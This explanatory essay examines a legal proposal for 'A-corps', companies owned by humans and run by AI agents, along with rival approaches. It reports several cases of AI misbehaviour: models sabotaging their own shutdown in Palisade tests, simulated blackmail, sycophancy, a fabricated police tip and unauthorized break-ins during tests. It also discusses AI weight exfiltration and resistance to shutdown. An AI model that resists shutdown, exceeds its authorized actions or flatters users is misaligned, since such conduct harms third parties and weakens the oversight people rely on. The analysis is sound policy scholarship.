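# Algorithmic corporations: a proposal to make AI agents identifiable and liable through companies they run

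## Why it is hard to say which AI caused a harm

An algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, is a proposed kind of company that humans would own and AI systems would run. Yonathan Arbel and Peter Salib, who teach law at the universities of Alabama and Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, proposed it. In *How to Count AIs* (February 2026), they argue that the law can't determine who should pay for a harm without first identifying which AI acted. Legal scholars disagree about whether users or developers should pay, and about whether a victim should have to prove carelessness. Under any of these views, the victim needs a defendant, who may be hard to find when an AI agent caused the harm.

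An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, taking actions such as buying goods, writing code or sending messages. It runs on at least one model, a trained program such as Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's GPT. Each running copy of a model is an instance, and one agent may use many instances of one or more models. The person an agent acts for is called its principal, a term taken from law.

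A legal person is anything that can legally own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. Humans and companies are legal persons, but AI systems are not, so a victim cannot sue one. A victim can sue the company behind an AI's act but may not be paid in full. If the company owes more than it has, limited liability protects its owners, who lose at most what they put in. Courts make exceptions, for example after fraud or where the owners gave the company far too little money for the risks it ran. A judge may then order the owners to pay the company's debts, which is known as piercing the corporate veil.

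### The home network

Arbel and colleagues open with an invented case set in 2030. One Saturday morning, the Claude app on someone's phone offers to speed up a slow internet connection, and the owner taps "Yes". The Claude agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult an analysis service that runs on GPT-7. A cluster of small, cheap agents built on Qwen, a Chinese open-source model, probes the router's settings and looks for nearby access points. Alexa, Amazon's home assistant, coordinates with the rest and after twenty minutes announces that the connection could be 60% better. It offers the technical details, which the owner declines.

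Three months later, two FBI agents come to the door. The home network has been running through other people's access points, including one that belongs to a defense contractor. Some AI found weaknesses in how the routers let new devices join, entered default passwords and got in. The FBI agents call this unauthorized access to government systems, a felony.

The owner asks Claude to investigate. Claude finds that the Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced mapping service with its own AIs, and passed the data back to the Claude and GPT systems, which worked out the new configuration together. Something that identified itself as a Claude agent, build 3847.20b, authorized one of the routes, but nobody claims that agent. MeshBoost says its AIs only relay what users provide. Alexa, Claude and GPT all report that they followed the owner's settings. The Qwen agents shut down months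 ago.

It is unclear how many AI actors the story contains. The Claudes might be one agent, since they began as identical copies, or eighteen, since each had its own task and memory. The GPT modules come from another company, but they worked so closely with the Claudes that one could count them as part of the same agent. Perhaps the Qwens were only extensions of that agent.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems, thin identity and thick identity. Thin identity links an AI's action to a human who may have to answer for it. In the story, the FBI could use it to find out whose agent build 3847.20b was. Thick identity sorts AI systems into lasting units, each with its own coherent goals, that the law can usefully punish or reward. A court could use it to determine which of the Claudes, GPTs and Qwens belonged together, so that a penalty would fall on whatever had planned the intrusion.

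Thin identity is the more familiar of the two. Banks already have to establish who their customers are, so that investigators can trace money to a person, and other scholars have proposed schemes that could do something similar for AI. But the people involved have reasons to resist. Arbel and colleagues imagine that the real culprit was a user in an American state who stripped the safeguards from a single instance of GPT-7 and told it to build a network of hijacked machines through "optimization" services. GPT-7 started fifteen Qwen instances, which set a trap for an innocent Claude. The build number in the logs is then nearly useless as evidence, because it is only what one AI called itself. They also imagine a version in which nobody meant harm, where a MeshBoost AI wrongly vouched for the routers or a Claude subagent just assumed they were open to the public. Even then, every user and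 developer in the chain would prefer an untraceable AI, because a traceable one may lead to a lawsuit. Starting a fresh instance is also far easier than stealing a human identity or setting up a shell company.

### Why a liable human may not be enough

Even if thin identity traced every act of every AI to a named person, that person might be dead, abroad, or too poor to pay damages. Arbel and colleagues consider these lesser obstacles, and their main argument concerns principals who are present, able to pay, and not at fault.

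They imagine a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage in a legal system that can hold only Walmart liable. Sometimes Walmart should be liable, because a manager may have ordered the killing, company policy may have encouraged it, or better hiring and supervision would easily have prevented it. But a murderous employee usually acts for private reasons that the company cannot detect, and it could not stop him without watching everyone all the time. The employee knows his own plans, so he can monitor himself effortlessly and choose not to kill. If the law cannot hold him liable, it gives up the easiest way to prevent the murder.

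The three retell the story in *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, on Columbia Law School's corporate law blog, the CLS Blue Sky Blog, but contrast the employee with Walmart's shareholders. That version is weaker because limited liability shields shareholders whoever the wrongdoer is, while the dispute over AI is mainly about the firm or person that made or deployed the agent. That party's position is closer to Walmart's own, and employers often do pay for what their staff do in the course of the job, even when no manager was at fault.

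The analogy to employees holds only if principals cannot watch AI agents closely and the agents have aims of their own. The case for the first condition is strong. Someone who asks an agent to organize a poetry reading leaves it to choose the venue, draw up the guest list and resolve scheduling conflicts. The user could review every step, but then the agent would save hardly any work. Arbel and colleagues observe that most software engineers let the agent finish and step in only if they are unhappy with the result.

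According to the paper, an AI model's goals come from several sources. Pretraining on a large amount of text gives it no particular aim beyond predicting what comes next. Developers then reward good answers and penalize bad ones, and the model generalizes from those examples, not always as they hoped. The paper compares this to a puppy that learns not to urinate in the living room and concludes that the bedroom is allowed. Further training rewards the model for solving problems with checkable answers, such as proofs and coding tasks, and this seems to instill a general tendency to persist until it reaches a goal. When the model is in use, the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the model's surroundings also shape its goals. All these inputs are vague and often conflict, and no single human sets or even sees all of them.

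As evidence of the resulting gap, Arbel and colleagues cite a version of ChatGPT that learned to flatter users so much that it encouraged dangerous ideas, and simulations in which leading models sometimes attempted blackmail when faced with conflicting goals. Both examples support the claim that AI systems do things nobody asked for, but they give less support to the claim that a particular agent has stable aims that a penalty could frustrate. The chatbot's flattery was a habit from training that appeared in many separate conversations, and it is not obvious that the chatbot was following a plan in any of them.

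### Anna and Betty

If the law is to punish AIs, it has to punish the right ones. Arbel and colleagues explain what this means using the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin does something wrong, the authorities blame Anna.

In the first case, Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna. If Betty commits fraud and a court fines Anna, Betty carries on because the fine cost her nothing. The law therefore has to tell the twins apart and penalize Betty for what she does.

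Now suppose the twins share a goal and neither cares which of them achieves it. Anna will confess to Betty's frauds so that Betty stays free to commit more. She may also give Betty all her money before a court can seize it. Telling the twins apart no longer helps, because punishing one doesn't stop the other from pursuing their goal. The law has to treat them as a single agent and punish both when either offends.

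Punishment therefore has to follow the structure of goals, which can't be reliably inferred from the number of bodies or running programs. Copies of one model could share a goal or have separate ones. An AI that wants the user to get help loses nothing if a copy provides it, but an AI that wants to be the one who helps may care as little about its copies as the first Betty does about Anna.

There is a little experimental evidence on whether AI models treat their copies as part of themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite July 2025 tests by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behavior in AI systems, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again after a shutdown, those that already resisted did so more often. Arbel and colleagues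 infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The inference is shaky, because being told that the shutdown was permanent could alone account for the change.

### Six obstacles to counting agents

Arbel and colleagues borrow from the philosophy of personal identity to draw boundaries between agents. On a view they trace to John Locke, mental states belong to one thinker if they are disposed to interact with each other, and with no others, the way beliefs and desires do. Their own test is looser than a philosopher's would be. It does not require consciousness, and a collection of AI systems counts as one agent if it behaves as though it were rationally pursuing a coherent set of goals. Even this test is hard to apply, for six reasons.

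In a swarm, such as the seventeen Claudes, it is difficult to find the separate bundles of beliefs and desires that the test requires. Models from different companies also cooperate readily, so counting by brand or model may split a single agent into several. Copying adds choices that have no counterpart in human life, because a developer or an agent can duplicate a model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the weights together with their instructions, or an entire conversation so far. If two copies each inherit a different part of the original's psychology, it is unclear which, if either, is the original.

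The question of what counts as one AI already affects company policy. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its models, partly because some models have acted to avoid shutdown. Arbel and colleagues point out that this promise can reassure an AI only if what is preserved shares its goals. If the agent is actually a single conversation, or a swarm with a common memory, preserving the weights may not reassure it.

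Agents also change over time. One may receive new weights, instructions and memories until no part of the first version remains, and the test does not specify how much an agent can change and still count as the same one. Some instances work for years while others exist for seconds, so a general rule is hard to find, and there may be nothing left to punish, as with the Qwen agents. Finally, an agent's goals are hard to observe. Anyone with access can look at a model's weights, but researchers understand only part of what they mean and have to infer goals largely from behavior. Two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals, or differently while pursuing the same one.

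### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip through a Philadelphia police website on unsolved murders, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model made up a sighting of someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch.

Anthropic had told the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. The instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but they did not rule out sending forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists sensitive forms that Claude should not have submitted among several kinds of misstep, and rates the real-world impact of the cases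 as minimal. The company discovered the tip on September 28 and told the police on October 7, 81 days after the model sent it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police had not known about the tip until then. They searched their records and found it marked as spam; it had never reached an investigator. The department called the delay "unacceptable".

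This case is good evidence that thin identity is missing today. The tip read as if a human witness had written it, and the police learned its origin only because the developer, Anthropic, went through its own records and came forward. An anonymous user with an open-source model would have had little reason to do either. The case has almost no bearing on thick identity, because only one model acted, in a test its own developer was running, and it was clear which company was responsible once Anthropic came forward. The case even gives some support to holding only humans accountable, since one more line in the instructions might have prevented the tip.

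Anthropic's more serious incidents of the same year did not involve swarms either. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four break-ins to outside systems during security tests. Anthropic found that in each one, a single Claude instance acted without trying to coordinate with other agents. The break-ins were still hard to find. Anthropic's first search missed a batch of transcripts that contained the fourth, and it then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. Anthropic was searching its own records for its own models' actions, whereas in the home-network story any surviving records would be held by Anthropic, the GPT-7 service, Amazon, MeshBoost and whoever ran the Qwens.

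## How an algorithmic corporation would work, and why its authors expect it to obey the law

Arbel and colleagues would give AI systems one lawful way to spend money, sign contracts and hold property, through a registered company. They would treat everything that acts through that company as a single actor, instead of trying to work out how many agents took part in the home-network break-in. Courts already treat ordinary corporations this way. A company remains the same legal person and keeps its debts even if all its staff and shareholders change.

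### Owners, keys and tokens

Someone who wanted an AI agent to do business would first register an A-corp and disclose its owners, which many American states do not require for a limited liability company (LLC). A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record, as with land. Each A-corp would also have a unique number, like a passport number, because trade names are easy to confuse. States already number their companies, but customers rarely see the numbers. An A-corp would present its number in every transaction.

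Like any company, the A-corp would be a legal person with its own property. This would also suit its owners, since someone who would never give an agent access to a personal bank account could put a few hundred dollars into an A-corp and let the agent spend that.

An ordinary company acts through people a court can identify individually. Shareholders elect directors, directors appoint managers, and managers hire staff. AIs can't fill these posts as long as nobody can tell where one AI ends and the next begins, so Arbel and colleagues replace the chain of appointments with a digital key. Any AI that has the owner key can spend the A-corp's money, bind it to contracts and settle its lawsuits. In their paper, the human owner gives the key to a managing AI, called the keyholder. In their later post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, the government issues the key when the owner forms the company.

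The keyholder can then issue tokens, which are digital permissions for other AIs to take specified actions on the A-corp's behalf. A token can expire on a set date, cover only certain kinds of transaction or cap the sums involved, and the keyholder can revoke it. Office software already works like this. On Slack, a workplace messaging service, managers may be able to open new channels while other staff can only post. If someone's laptop is stolen, the IT department can cancel that person's access without affecting anyone else's.

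### An $80 purchase and a $150 purchase

Arbel and colleagues illustrate the scheme with "Personal Assistant A-corp #47291", whose keyholder is the Claude agent from the home-network story. The agent gives each of its seventeen copies a token. Instance 1 may inspect the network settings but not change them. Instance 5 may look into optimization services but needs permission to pay for one. Instance 12 may make purchases of up to $100. The GPT-7 service may read the settings and give advice, and the Qwens may look at nearby routers and take notes.

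Suppose instance 12 orders an $80 signal booster from an online shop. It sends the order with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check with a matching public key. The shop finds the public key in a national registry of A-corps, which also records what each key allows. The signature is genuine and the price is under the limit, so the sale goes through. An order for a $150 router would fail to verify even with a genuine signature, because the price is over the limit, just as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit. Each check might take 100 to 300 milliseconds. Web browsers already check the identity of websites in a similar way billions of times a day.

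The shop doesn't need to know whether instance 12 is the same agent as instance 5, or whether it will still exist tomorrow. An A-corp's permissions would also be in the registry, whereas a seller who deals with an LLC's human representative may have to wonder what the owners authorized or told the representative in private.

Suppose the booster knocks out a neighbor's network. An investigator would start with the signature on the order, which identifies instance 12's token. The token leads to the owner key behind it, the key leads to A-corp #47291, and the A-corp's registry entry leads to the human owner. This works even if instance 12 shut down months ago. A signature is also much harder to fake than a build number in a log, although someone who stole the key could produce a valid one.

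However, an AI leaves a signature only where somebody requires one. The intruders in the story used default passwords to log in to routers that didn't check for a token. The Qwens' restricted token would have stopped them from buying anything for the A-corp, but not from logging in. Investigators might have found signed orders and messages from around the same time, which is more than the FBI had, but no signature on the break-in itself.

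The proposal also leaves unclear how public the owner's name would be. Arbel and colleagues write that A-corps publicly tie AI actions to known humans. Yet they compare the credential to a credit card, which a shop can accept without learning who the cardholder is, and suggest that investigators could obtain the owner's name if needed. A public list of owners would be far more useful to a victim who wanted to sue, but owners who valued their privacy would prefer a list that only investigators could open.

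### Who would pay

An ordinary company sometimes escapes liability for harm done by an employee because a court finds that the act was not part of the job. An A-corp could not use this defense. Anything an AI did under the A-corp's credentials would be the A-corp's own act, and the company could not argue that a subagent had exceeded its authority, because in law no such subagent exists. The $150 order is not a problem under this rule, since the shop never accepted it.

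The rule is harder to apply to harm that involves no credentials. Arbel and colleagues write that without its certificate, an A-corp has legally done nothing. That makes sense for contracts, but taken literally it would let an A-corp deny responsibility for a router break-in or a car accident whenever the AI responsible had presented no credentials. They can hardly intend this, since they want A-corps to be liable for accidents, but they would need a further rule for linking unsigned acts to a company.

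An A-corp's owners would have limited liability by default. Arbel and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that people would still be accountable enough. Owners would still lose their stake, and courts could still pierce the corporate veil and hold them personally liable, for example if they had mixed the company's assets with their own. Agency law would bind people who authorized an A-corp to negotiate for them. Anyone who ordered a wrongful act, or carelessly or deliberately built a harmful AI, would remain liable, in some cases criminally. On this view, existing rules already cover many of the cases in which a human could have prevented the harm, and making owners pay for harm that no one could have prevented has no deterrent effect.

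Liability may still prevent harm when an owner can't supervise an agent. The owner can decide not to use the agent, or to use it for something less dangerous, and is more likely to consider this if accidents are expensive. Even where liability prevents nothing, it can compensate the victim.

Their other reason is that limited liability would encourage people to use A-corps, much as it encourages people to start ordinary businesses. This incentive looks weak while people can get the same protection by forming an LLC that uses AI agents, in many states without disclosing who owns it.

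Arbel and colleagues would weaken limited liability, or even give it up, if experience showed that owners should pay more often. The law would then widen veil piercing, strengthen the rule that makes employers pay for their employees' acts or, at the limit, make owners liable for everything the A-corp owes. They also want courts to be strict with owners who abuse the corporate form, for example by splitting assets among many companies, because AI systems are opaque and new companies are easy to set up.

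### Why control would follow goals

Arbel and colleagues claim that A-corps would solve thick identity as well as thin identity, the link to a human, and that nobody would have to look inside an AI to find its goals. Their argument starts from the "resource constraint thesis", that an agent can't achieve any goal without resources. An AI that runs a vending machine needs stock and money to buy more. An AI in a regulated trade may need a license, which they also count as a resource. Every AI needs computing power to run. Extra food improves a person's thinking only up to a point, but an AI with more computing power can run more copies, reason for longer and remember more.

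Whoever controls these resources therefore has leverage over the AI, whatever its goals are. This leverage works even if the AI doesn't fear punishment as a human would, as long as it recognizes that it will fail if it runs out of resources.

Writers on AI risk, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, have usually considered it dangerous that AI agents with very different goals would all try to acquire resources. Arbel and colleagues also expect this, but see it as an opportunity, because courts can take away resources that AIs hold through A-corps. An A-corp earns money for its AIs to use when it keeps its contracts, and loses money in damages when it harms people.

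A penalty on the company works only if the AIs that control it share a coherent set of goals. Otherwise the court may punish one AI for what another did. The keyholder benefits from help, because copies can work in parallel and other models may be cheaper or more skilled. But if it gave full control to an AI with different goals, that AI could spend the company's money on its own projects. The keyholder could not sue to get the money back, since no court would recognize it as a separate party. The other AI might also commit crimes that put all of the A-corp's assets at risk.

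A careful keyholder would therefore share broad powers only with AIs it was confident had the same goals. It might give moderate powers to a useful AI whose goals partly matched its own, and very narrow powers to one it distrusted.

Whether an AI agent could trust exact copies of itself depends on whether its goals are indexical, meaning that they count as achieved only if the agent itself achieves them. For example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro is not satisfied when a friend climbs it. A Claude instance that wants users to get help, from whichever instance, could share the owner key with its copies, because they would spend the money as it would. The copies would end up running one company together, and a fine would affect all of them. An instance that wants to be the one who helps could not share the key, because each copy would want the money for itself. Those copies would stay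 apart or work under tight limits. Courts would not need to find out which kind of goal the copies had for either outcome to occur.

### Flights to Istanbul and Copenhagen

Copies with different instructions are harder to judge. Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other to Copenhagen. Each might find any flight for the user fairly acceptable, or they might compete over the destination.

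Suppose the Istanbul agent has the owner key and the Copenhagen agent asks for a share in running the A-corp. The Istanbul agent might at first let the Copenhagen agent do no more than research the price of a car to the airport. It could then allow the Copenhagen agent to book the best-priced car and, if that went well, gradually extend its powers. The Copenhagen agent has a reason to accept, because it can't book anything without access to an A-corp. It would help with the goals the two agents share and give up on sending the user to Copenhagen.

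The A-corp could even employ AIs whose goals differed from its own. These AIs could not receive wages, because they cannot legally own money, but the keyholder could let them spend a little of the company's resources on their own goals. Arbel and colleagues compare this to an ordinary business, whose founders look for partners who share their vision but are happy to hire stock clerks who don't. They admit in a footnote that the human owner may object. An owner would not naturally want to fund an AI's private goals and could take the money out and close the company, although the owner of a profitable A-corp might find the expense worthwhile.

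Keyholders would sometimes misjudge other AIs. An AI may not know its own goals, and knowing them would not tell it the goals of another company's model. A keyholder could refuse to share power, but a single instance can do far less than a thousand models working in parallel. If it shared power with a rival, each would have a reason to spend the A-corp's money before the other did. The A-corp would soon be unable to pay for the computing power its managers run on, and it would stop operating.

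Arbel and colleagues call this selection. The A-corps that lasted would be those in which control and goals matched, whether through good judgment or luck. Developers would build models that were better at running A-corps, and users would learn which ones to choose. In a surviving A-corp, the AIs with the most power would also be the ones whose goals suffered most when a court took its assets, so they would take precautions against causing harm even if none cared about the law for its own sake.

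The support for this is an analogy with human firms, which better explains why an A-corp would act coherently than why it would obey the law. Selection removes companies that waste money, but it would not remove an A-corp whose AIs worked together smoothly, broke the law at a profit and rarely got caught. If the mechanism works, it produces an actor that penalties can influence, and whether that actor obeys the law depends on how likely and how large the penalties are.

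### Shutdown and escape

Arbel and colleagues think A-corps could also help with technical alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. An agent's survival could mean the survival of its company rather than of a conversation or a set of weights. The agent would survive the shutdown of one Claude instance as long as its A-corp kept its property and contracts, but would end if the A-corp were dissolved, even if the weights still existed. They expect selection to favor AIs with indexical goals in which "I" refers to the A-corp, so that "I want to make users happy" means the A-corp should make users happy. Such an AI would have less reason to resist when a developer replaced or modified a single instance.

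They make a similar argument about an AI that secretly copies its weights to an outside server. The copy can't do anything until someone runs it, and without its own A-corp, it would struggle to buy computing power, because sellers would prefer customers they could sue. The argument assumes the copy has to buy computing power and can't steal it.

They don't present this as a complete solution, since some instances may care about their own existence as well as their company's and could still resist shutdown. They claim its advantage is precision, because the law defines exactly when a company ceases to exist and researchers could test whether an AI tries to prevent that.

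### Why registration would have to be compulsory

Some people would deal only with A-corps even if the law did not require it. A lender or a customer who pays in advance wants someone they can sue if things go wrong, and would value a company with a track record and enough money to cover the damage. However, Arbel and colleagues expect this demand to be insufficient in four situations.

- **Accidents between strangers.** A pedestrian has no chance to check the credentials of the AI driving the car that hits them. Neither does someone whose property an autonomous drone damages.
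- **Deceptive agents.** An AI can claim to belong to an A-corp when it doesn't. A careful business would check, but others would fall for it, as people do with phishing emails.
- **Complicit counterparties.** Buyers of illegal goods and money launderers want anonymity too, so neither side of the deal would ask for credentials.
- **Willful blindness.** An honest business may still prefer not to check, because checking costs money and drives some customers away, and it is harder to blame a business for what it didn't know.

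They therefore want the law to require AI agents that take economically significant actions to belong to a registered A-corp and present its credentials. Businesses and platforms would have to check those credentials, much as banks verify their customers' identities. A business that didn't might share liability for any harm the agent caused. Unregistered agents would lose access to the legitimate financial system, and presenting false credentials could be a crime.

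The proposal is weakest against AI agents that pass for people, like the one behind the false tip in Philadelphia. A business would have to verify credentials only when dealing with an AI, and humans acting for themselves would face no new checks, so such an agent could avoid the whole system. Arbel and colleagues call for penalties and ways to detect deception, but they don't explain how a website would tell an unregistered agent from a human visitor.

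A lighter version of the mandate would cover only areas such as finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and driving. By June 2026, the three were asking in their CLS Blue Sky Blog post for mandatory registration in "high-stakes domains like finance and healthcare" and calling their demands modest. A narrower mandate would be easier to pass, but it might not cover a home assistant that shops for a faster connection.

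The registry could grow out of those that American states already keep for companies. Arbel and colleagues see arguments for a federal registry but don't defend one. They point to a precedent in Wyoming and Tennessee, which recognize decentralized autonomous organizations, bodies that govern themselves partly through software. These organizations often run on a blockchain, a shared ledger that needs no central authority and lets its users stay anonymous. A-corps should probably not use a blockchain, because the state is supposed to know who owns them.

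An A-corp from Delaware might do business in Singapore, Germany and Brazil on the same day, so countries would eventually have to recognize each other's A-corps, as they already do with ordinary companies. Reaching agreement would be slow, but Arbel and colleagues expect that if a few major jurisdictions acted alone, others would have strong reasons to adopt similar rules.

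## Rival answers: human responsibility, bans, AI rights and the first bills

Lawyers have debated legal personhood for AI since at least 1992, when the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked, in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences*, whether an AI could serve as a trustee or claim constitutional rights. In 2015, Shawn Bayern argued that company law may already let software run a legal entity. Someone could form an LLC, bind it by agreement to do whatever a program decides, and then withdraw, leaving a company with no human members. The European Parliament suggested in 2017 that the most sophisticated robots might one day become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, but the idea never became law.

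Arbel and colleagues, like Bayern, would make a company, not the AI, the legal person, but they would require the company to have a disclosed human owner. Some scholars would give AIs less legal status than this, and others more.

### Leaving responsibility with people

In *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), Jack Balkin of Yale argued that because the law doesn't treat AI systems as having rights or responsibilities, it must decide how to divide these among the humans involved. This approach has the advantage that developers and users are already legal persons, often have assets or insurance, and can be sent to prison. They also choose which AIs to build and what to use them for, and they may choose less carefully if a company they set up will be held liable instead.

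Some wrongs, such as fraud, depend on what the wrongdoer intended, but an AI may not intend anything in the ordinary sense. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), Ian Ayres and Balkin suggest that courts could presume an AI intends the reasonably foreseeable consequences of what it does, and hold the people who deployed it responsible.

Arbel and colleagues would answer with the Walmart argument, that making people pay doesn't prevent harm they had no practical way to prevent. This argument works better against liability for carelessness than against strict liability, under which a defendant pays even after taking every reasonable precaution. A developer can't watch every agent, but it trains the model behind all of them, and expecting to pay for every accident would give it a reason to train more cautious models. The Walmart argument is strongest when it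 is hard to hold any such developer liable, for example because someone stripped the safeguards from an open-source model, or because several companies' models worked together and each developer can blame the others.

Maarten Herbosch, in *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), objected on more practical grounds that AI agents were still so limited, and had to consult humans so often, that there was less reason to treat them as persons. Arbel and colleagues replied that this already felt dated, since the length of tasks that agents could complete with a 50% success rate had been doubling about every seven months. Later events support their reply. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that opened in April 2026 as an experiment. Its AI agent, Luna, makes decisions about stock and prices, hires employees and posts monthly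 updates on the shop's blog. Herbosch's description of the technology is now out of date, but the case for human liability may still hold, because people can be responsible for an agent they rarely supervise.

California already bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm on its own. Under the law, AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, defendants can still argue that the AI didn't cause the harm, or that nobody could have foreseen it. The law helps only victims who can tell whose AI it was. Similarly, an A-corp could not blame a subagent. Its owner's liability would be less clear. A victim might argue that the owner had "used" the AI and been personally careless, and limited liability does not protect owners from claims over their own carelessness.

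At least three states have ruled out personhood for AI itself. Idaho did so in 2022. North Dakota excluded AI from its legal definition of a person in 2023, and Utah passed a law in 2024 that also denies personhood to land, plants and the weather. An A-corp would probably be compatible with these laws because the AI would have no rights of its own, although a hostile court might see the company as a way around them.

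### Banning companies without human controllers

The law professor Lynn LoPucki objects to the companies too. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that companies with no human controller would prosper first and most in crime and terrorism, where they would have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. Unlike a human, an algorithm doesn't risk prison for running a criminal company. The company's identity would also let the algorithm trade and build up wealth without revealing that no human was in charge.

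LoPucki doubted that any one government could stop algorithms from running companies. Many governments, and American states in particular, don't know who controls the companies they register. Jurisdictions also compete for registrations, so if one banned algorithm-run companies, they could re-register wherever the rules were weakest.

Arbel and colleagues think A-corps would make crime harder, because registration would tie each one to an owner. To deal with lax jurisdictions, they propose controlling access to things AIs need no matter where their company is registered, especially American markets and computing power. An A-corp from a country with weak rules could be barred from selling to American customers or renting servers from American providers until it met American standards.

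This would work better for large AI models, which need a data center, than for small ones that run on a home computer. It also depends on sellers recognizing when a customer is an AI. But a ban would face the same difficulty, because officials can't enforce it if they can't tell that an algorithm runs a company. Under the A-corp scheme, honest businesses would at least have a legal way to use AI managers and no need to hide them.

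LoPucki was probably right to expect competition between jurisdictions. When Delaware lawmakers passed a resolution asking for a bill on AI agents in corporate governance, State Senator Stephanie Hansen welcomed it as "putting Delaware ahead of other states", according to Delaware News.

### If AI-run companies grow rich

Even law-abiding A-corps could be a problem if they came to own much of the economy. People might lose their jobs, their income and eventually their political influence, a process known as gradual disempowerment. Arbel and colleagues answer that automation will make someone rich with or without A-corps, and that without them the money may go to the few companies that own the technology. Governments could tax A-corps and give the proceeds to workers who lose their jobs, or to everyone.

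They add that taxes may distort an AI's behavior less than a person's. Someone who keeps less of each extra dollar may work less to have more leisure, but an AI may have no clear sense of leisure. This argument leaves out the human owner, who might invest less in an A-corp if taxes took more of its profit.

Taxation is a better answer to inequality than to the loss of power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments serve their citizens partly because they depend on citizens' work and taxes. A state that raised most of its revenue from A-corps would depend less on its people.

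Arbel and colleagues count on voters to keep control. Voters could keep AIs out of critical sectors, or let an A-corp grow only if it has a trustworthy record. They could also require developers to vary how they train their models, so that AIs don't all have the same goals. These measures would probably have to come early, since rich A-corps could lobby against them as ordinary companies do.

### Giving AIs rights of their own

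Salib and Goldstein, two of the three people who proposed the A-corp, go further in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They argue that advanced AIs should be able to hold property, make contracts and sue in their own names. They worry about conflict between humans and AIs with different goals. If either side could gain a lasting advantage by disabling the other, the two would face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by attacking, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off at peace.

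Trade could give AIs and people a reason not to attack each other. If an AI can earn money by working for people, and courts enforce its contracts, both sides gain a little from every exchange and would lose all future gains by attacking. Salib and Goldstein think a right to be spared needless harm, such as some animals have, would do little to prevent conflict.

The A-corp offers AIs less than property of their own would, since its human owner can take out the profits and close it down. An AI that wanted a secure future would have less reason to rely on it, so the argument about peace applies only in part. But victims would have a human owner to look for, and legislators would probably find the idea easier to accept.

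Neither proposal depends on AIs being conscious. Arbel and colleagues write that if AIs turned out to be conscious, that would be a separate reason to treat them as legal persons. The A-corp would not give them that status, because its rights would belong to the company.

### Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company

Governments have begun drafting their own laws. Argentina's government sent Congress a bill for "automated companies" on May 29, 2026. In Delaware, where more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered, a June 2 draft would create the Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. The draft came from a state committee that had been studying business uses of AI, according to Spotlight Delaware.

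John Nay, who runs the company Norm Ai, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, argue in a Fortune commentary that trying to prohibit autonomous software from doing business would fail (*Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, 2026). They make the case for the AIC instead, saying that a legal form would make the software's conduct traceable and give victims an entity to claim damages from. Arbel and colleagues defend the A-corp in much the same way, but its design differs from the AIC's.

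The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026) would set up a "regulatory sandbox", a supervised trial in which a business can ask for exemptions from particular state rules. Each test could last up to 24 months, and the law would expire three years after enactment unless lawmakers extended it. Using an AIC would be voluntary, unlike using an A-corp, which would be compulsory for AI agents that do significant business. Delaware would therefore learn only about the people least likely to hide, since they would have volunteered for supervision.

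**Ownership.** Each AIC would have exactly one owner, which could not be another AIC. The draft's definitions allow the owner to be an individual, but only an organization formed under Delaware law could apply to join the trial, and the applicant would become the owner. The owner's name would be on the public record, but the owner might be an LLC whose own owners are not. Regulators would learn more, including the name of a human contact and the legal history of key staff, but they would have to keep the application confidential. The draft closes the route that Bayern described, because an AIC without an owner would have to dissolve.

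**Registration and records.** An AIC would have to identify itself by including "Artificial Intelligence Company" or an abbreviation in its name. Before doing business with anyone, it would have to disclose its owner's name, a registration number, the date the test was due to end and where to complain. It would have no equivalent of an A-corp's tokens, so a shop could not look up whether the AI was allowed to spend $150. But the AI manager would have to document every action in a signed record, and the owner would have to keep business records from the test, including the AI's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after it ended. An A-corp's signatures would show which token authorized a purchase, while an AIC's records might also show how the AI came to make it.

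An AIC could test its business only with a "counterparty", and the draft's definition of that term excludes individuals. Read literally, the draft would prevent an AIC running a shop like Andon Market from serving individual customers.

The draft also assumes that someone can identify the AI in charge. The owner designates an AI agent as manager, and the company's operating agreement must summarize the agent's structure, abilities and training. No provision determines whether the agent is still the same manager after it copies itself. This may not matter much to a victim, who could sue the company anyway. It matters more for thick identity, because the draft has no owner key that one AI could share with others that had the same goals.

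**Human oversight.** An AIC's owner would have a larger role than an A-corp's. The owner would need to be able to shut the AI down. If the company lost its manager, the owner would have to run the business and appoint a new manager within 30 days. Only the owner could start a lawsuit in the company's name, while an A-corp's keyholder could settle its lawsuits. The secretary of state could order an AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to believe that its owner had broken the law or was about to. The owner could appeal to a committee that the secretary chairs, but the committee's decision would be final.

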